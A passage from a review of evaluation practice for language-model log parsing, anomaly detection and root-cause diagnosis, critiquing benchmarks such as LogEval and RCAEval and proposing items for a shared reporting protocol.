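The benchmark also records how many tokens a model produces and how long it takes for each entry, which many accuracy tests leave out.

The tasks are narrower than their names suggest. In the published example of fault diagnosis, the model reads a line about a processor configuration error and has to choose processor fault from three fault types. It does not have to find the faulty component or connect lines from different services. In the anomaly task, "normal" would be a reasonable answer for the shop's settings line, and the test would not measure whether the model could connect that line to the failed checkout.

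The scoring of summaries is also lenient. A summary counts as correct if its similarity to the reference is above 0.25, where 1 is the closest match, so many loosely related summaries would probably pass. The comparison for detection and diagnosis is uneven, because the older baseline methods use the ten lines before and after each entry, while the language models are given only the entry. A gap in scores between the two groups could therefore come from the extra lines.

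Repeating LogEval is difficult. When Beck and colleagues checked its repository in February 2025, they found neither parsing scripts nor any instructions. The 18 models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and providers may have withdrawn some of those offered only online. There is little sign that others have adopted LogEval. None of the other 69 anomaly-detection studies in *LLM4Log* names it as test data, although many use BGL or Thunderbird, which LogEval draws on for that task.

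Beck and colleagues make a more modest proposal for parsing, that every paper report grouping accuracy, parsing accuracy, the F1 of template accuracy and normalised edit distance on at least one version of LogHub, and preferably on other logs too. Each score matters for a different use.

Their set of scores had not caught on by the time Ma and colleagues finished their search, about seven months after it appeared. Among the parsing studies listed in *LLM4Log*, only LogRules seems to report all four kinds of score, and it uses plain edit distance. However, at least eight studies report grouping accuracy, parsing accuracy and a template-level F1 for each, so parsing has a partial convention. Researchers had already proposed those F1 scores alongside LogHub-2.0, and the convention probably spread because it came with a large set of labelled logs that people wanted to use.

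Hu and colleagues cite general guidelines for software engineering research that Barbara Kitchenham and others published in 2002. These ask researchers to describe their population, treatments and analysis in enough detail for others to repeat the study. If the papers that Hu and colleagues checked had followed this advice fully, readers would know which table of metrics each score came from. The guidelines are too old to cover prompts, temperature settings or models that providers update without notice. Beck and colleagues name model updates and temperature among the things that make parser results hard to compare, and Ma and colleagues found that many papers give too little detail about prompts and model settings for anyone to repeat the work exactly.

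Hu and colleagues propose adding a line of context beside every average. For RCD's lead over BARO on PetShop, the line would give the lead as 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 30.0. RCD is ahead in three of the four scenarios and 15.4 points behind in the worst one. The line would also include the input data, the share of valid answers and a note that failed answers score zero. Adding it takes researchers very little work if they have kept each method's answers. The proposal is too recent to judge its uptake fairly, but RCAEval's maintainers have since fixed the library problem and the duplicated column.

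### Why no protocol has settled

A common evaluation needs agreed labels, but people disagree about the labels in all three tasks. Annotators differ on which words of a log line are fixed text, operators may count a FATAL line as normal, and an agent may find a valid route to a diagnosis that the labels leave out. The choice of labels can also favour some methods. Beck and colleagues found that most language-model parsers did somewhat better on the corrected LogHub labels than on the originals, and that LogBatcher gained the most.

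Companies seldom release the most realistic logs because they contain user names, network addresses and details of company systems. Public logs avoid this problem, but models may have read them in training. A company could run outside methods on its own logs and publish only the scores, but then nobody outside could check the labels. Hu and colleagues were able to find the problems in RCAEval because its data and code were public.

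The tasks also produce different kinds of output. A parser returns a template, a detector returns a yes or no, and a diagnosis may be a component name, a ranked list or a page of explanation. No single metric can cover all of these, so a benchmark that includes several tasks, such as LogEval, still has to score each one separately.

Models change faster than researchers can publish evaluations of them. Of the 29 papers Beck and colleagues collected in January 2025, 23 used OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-3.5 was the most common model. Two years later, results for GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to what an engineer would get today. A protocol that specified the failures to test, the scoring and the number of runs could be reused for new models, but someone would have to pay for the new runs. Testing ten models three times each on OpenRCA's 335 failures, for example, would take 10,050 investigations.

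A single standard could also do harm, because researchers would aim for whatever it measured. The easiest things to measure are template matches, labels on single lines and component names. Many parsers that do well on LogHub already do badly on other logs. If the field's early standard had been to name the right service in a demonstration web shop, a rule that picks the noisiest service would have looked close to solving the problem. Explanations, repairs and rare faults would have received less attention because they are harder to score.

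This is a good argument against requiring everyone to use one data set and one score, but a much weaker one against common reporting rules, which leave researchers free to choose their own tests. If every detection paper gave its recall and false-alarm rate, the shop's engineer could work out the precision for her own share of faults, even if the share in the paper's test data was unrealistic.

### What a sufficient protocol would specify

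The table lists what a protocol would need to answer the engineer's question, who has proposed or used each part, and how much existing tests cover.

| Item | What to specify | Who proposed or used it | In an existing test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Version of the data and labels, the exact input files, and at least one unfamiliar log | Beck and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Partly: the parser replay added new audit logs to LogHub |
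| Split | Training on earlier logs and testing on later ones, with near-copies removed | Talukdar and colleagues, who compared both kinds of split | Yes, for detection: the tests of LogCDM and FAME kept logs in time order |
| Fault rate | Share of faults in the test, recall, false-alarm rate and share of cases flagged | Patel and colleagues, for the share flagged | Partly: papers often state the share of faults but test at only one |
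| Repeats | At least three runs, with the spread between them | Beck and colleagues; Bi and colleagues | Yes, in single studies |
| Baselines | A crude rule and an older method on the same input | Fang and colleagues; Hu and colleagues | Yes: the harder Train Ticket benchmark includes SimpleRCA |
| Answers | Every method's answer to every case, with failures counted as wrong | Hu and colleagues | Yes, in their own audit, but in none of the papers they could check |
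| Evidence check | Whether the evidence the agent collected supports its answer | Ma and colleagues; the developers of Cloud-OpsBench | Yes: Cloud-OpsBench, CTBench and OpenRCA 2.0 |
| Cost | Tokens, time and price per case | Cui and colleagues, for tokens and time | Yes: LogEval, except for price |
| Human outcome | Repair time with and without the tool, including when the tool is wrong | Ma and colleagues, who call for studies centred on operators | No benchmark; companies report ratings and estimates |

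Existing tests cover most of the items, but each covers only some. Cloud-OpsBench probably comes closest for diagnosis, since it gives every agent the same stored replies and checks the evidence. But it uses faults that researchers injected into demonstration applications, and it does not measure what engineers do with the answers.

The items also have to share limited money and time. An evidence check needs experts to label each case, which keeps benchmarks small and comparisons between agents uncertain. Publishing every answer takes far less money and time because it needs only one file, and it would let other researchers recompute the averages, the spread across systems and the number of failed cases without rerunning anything.
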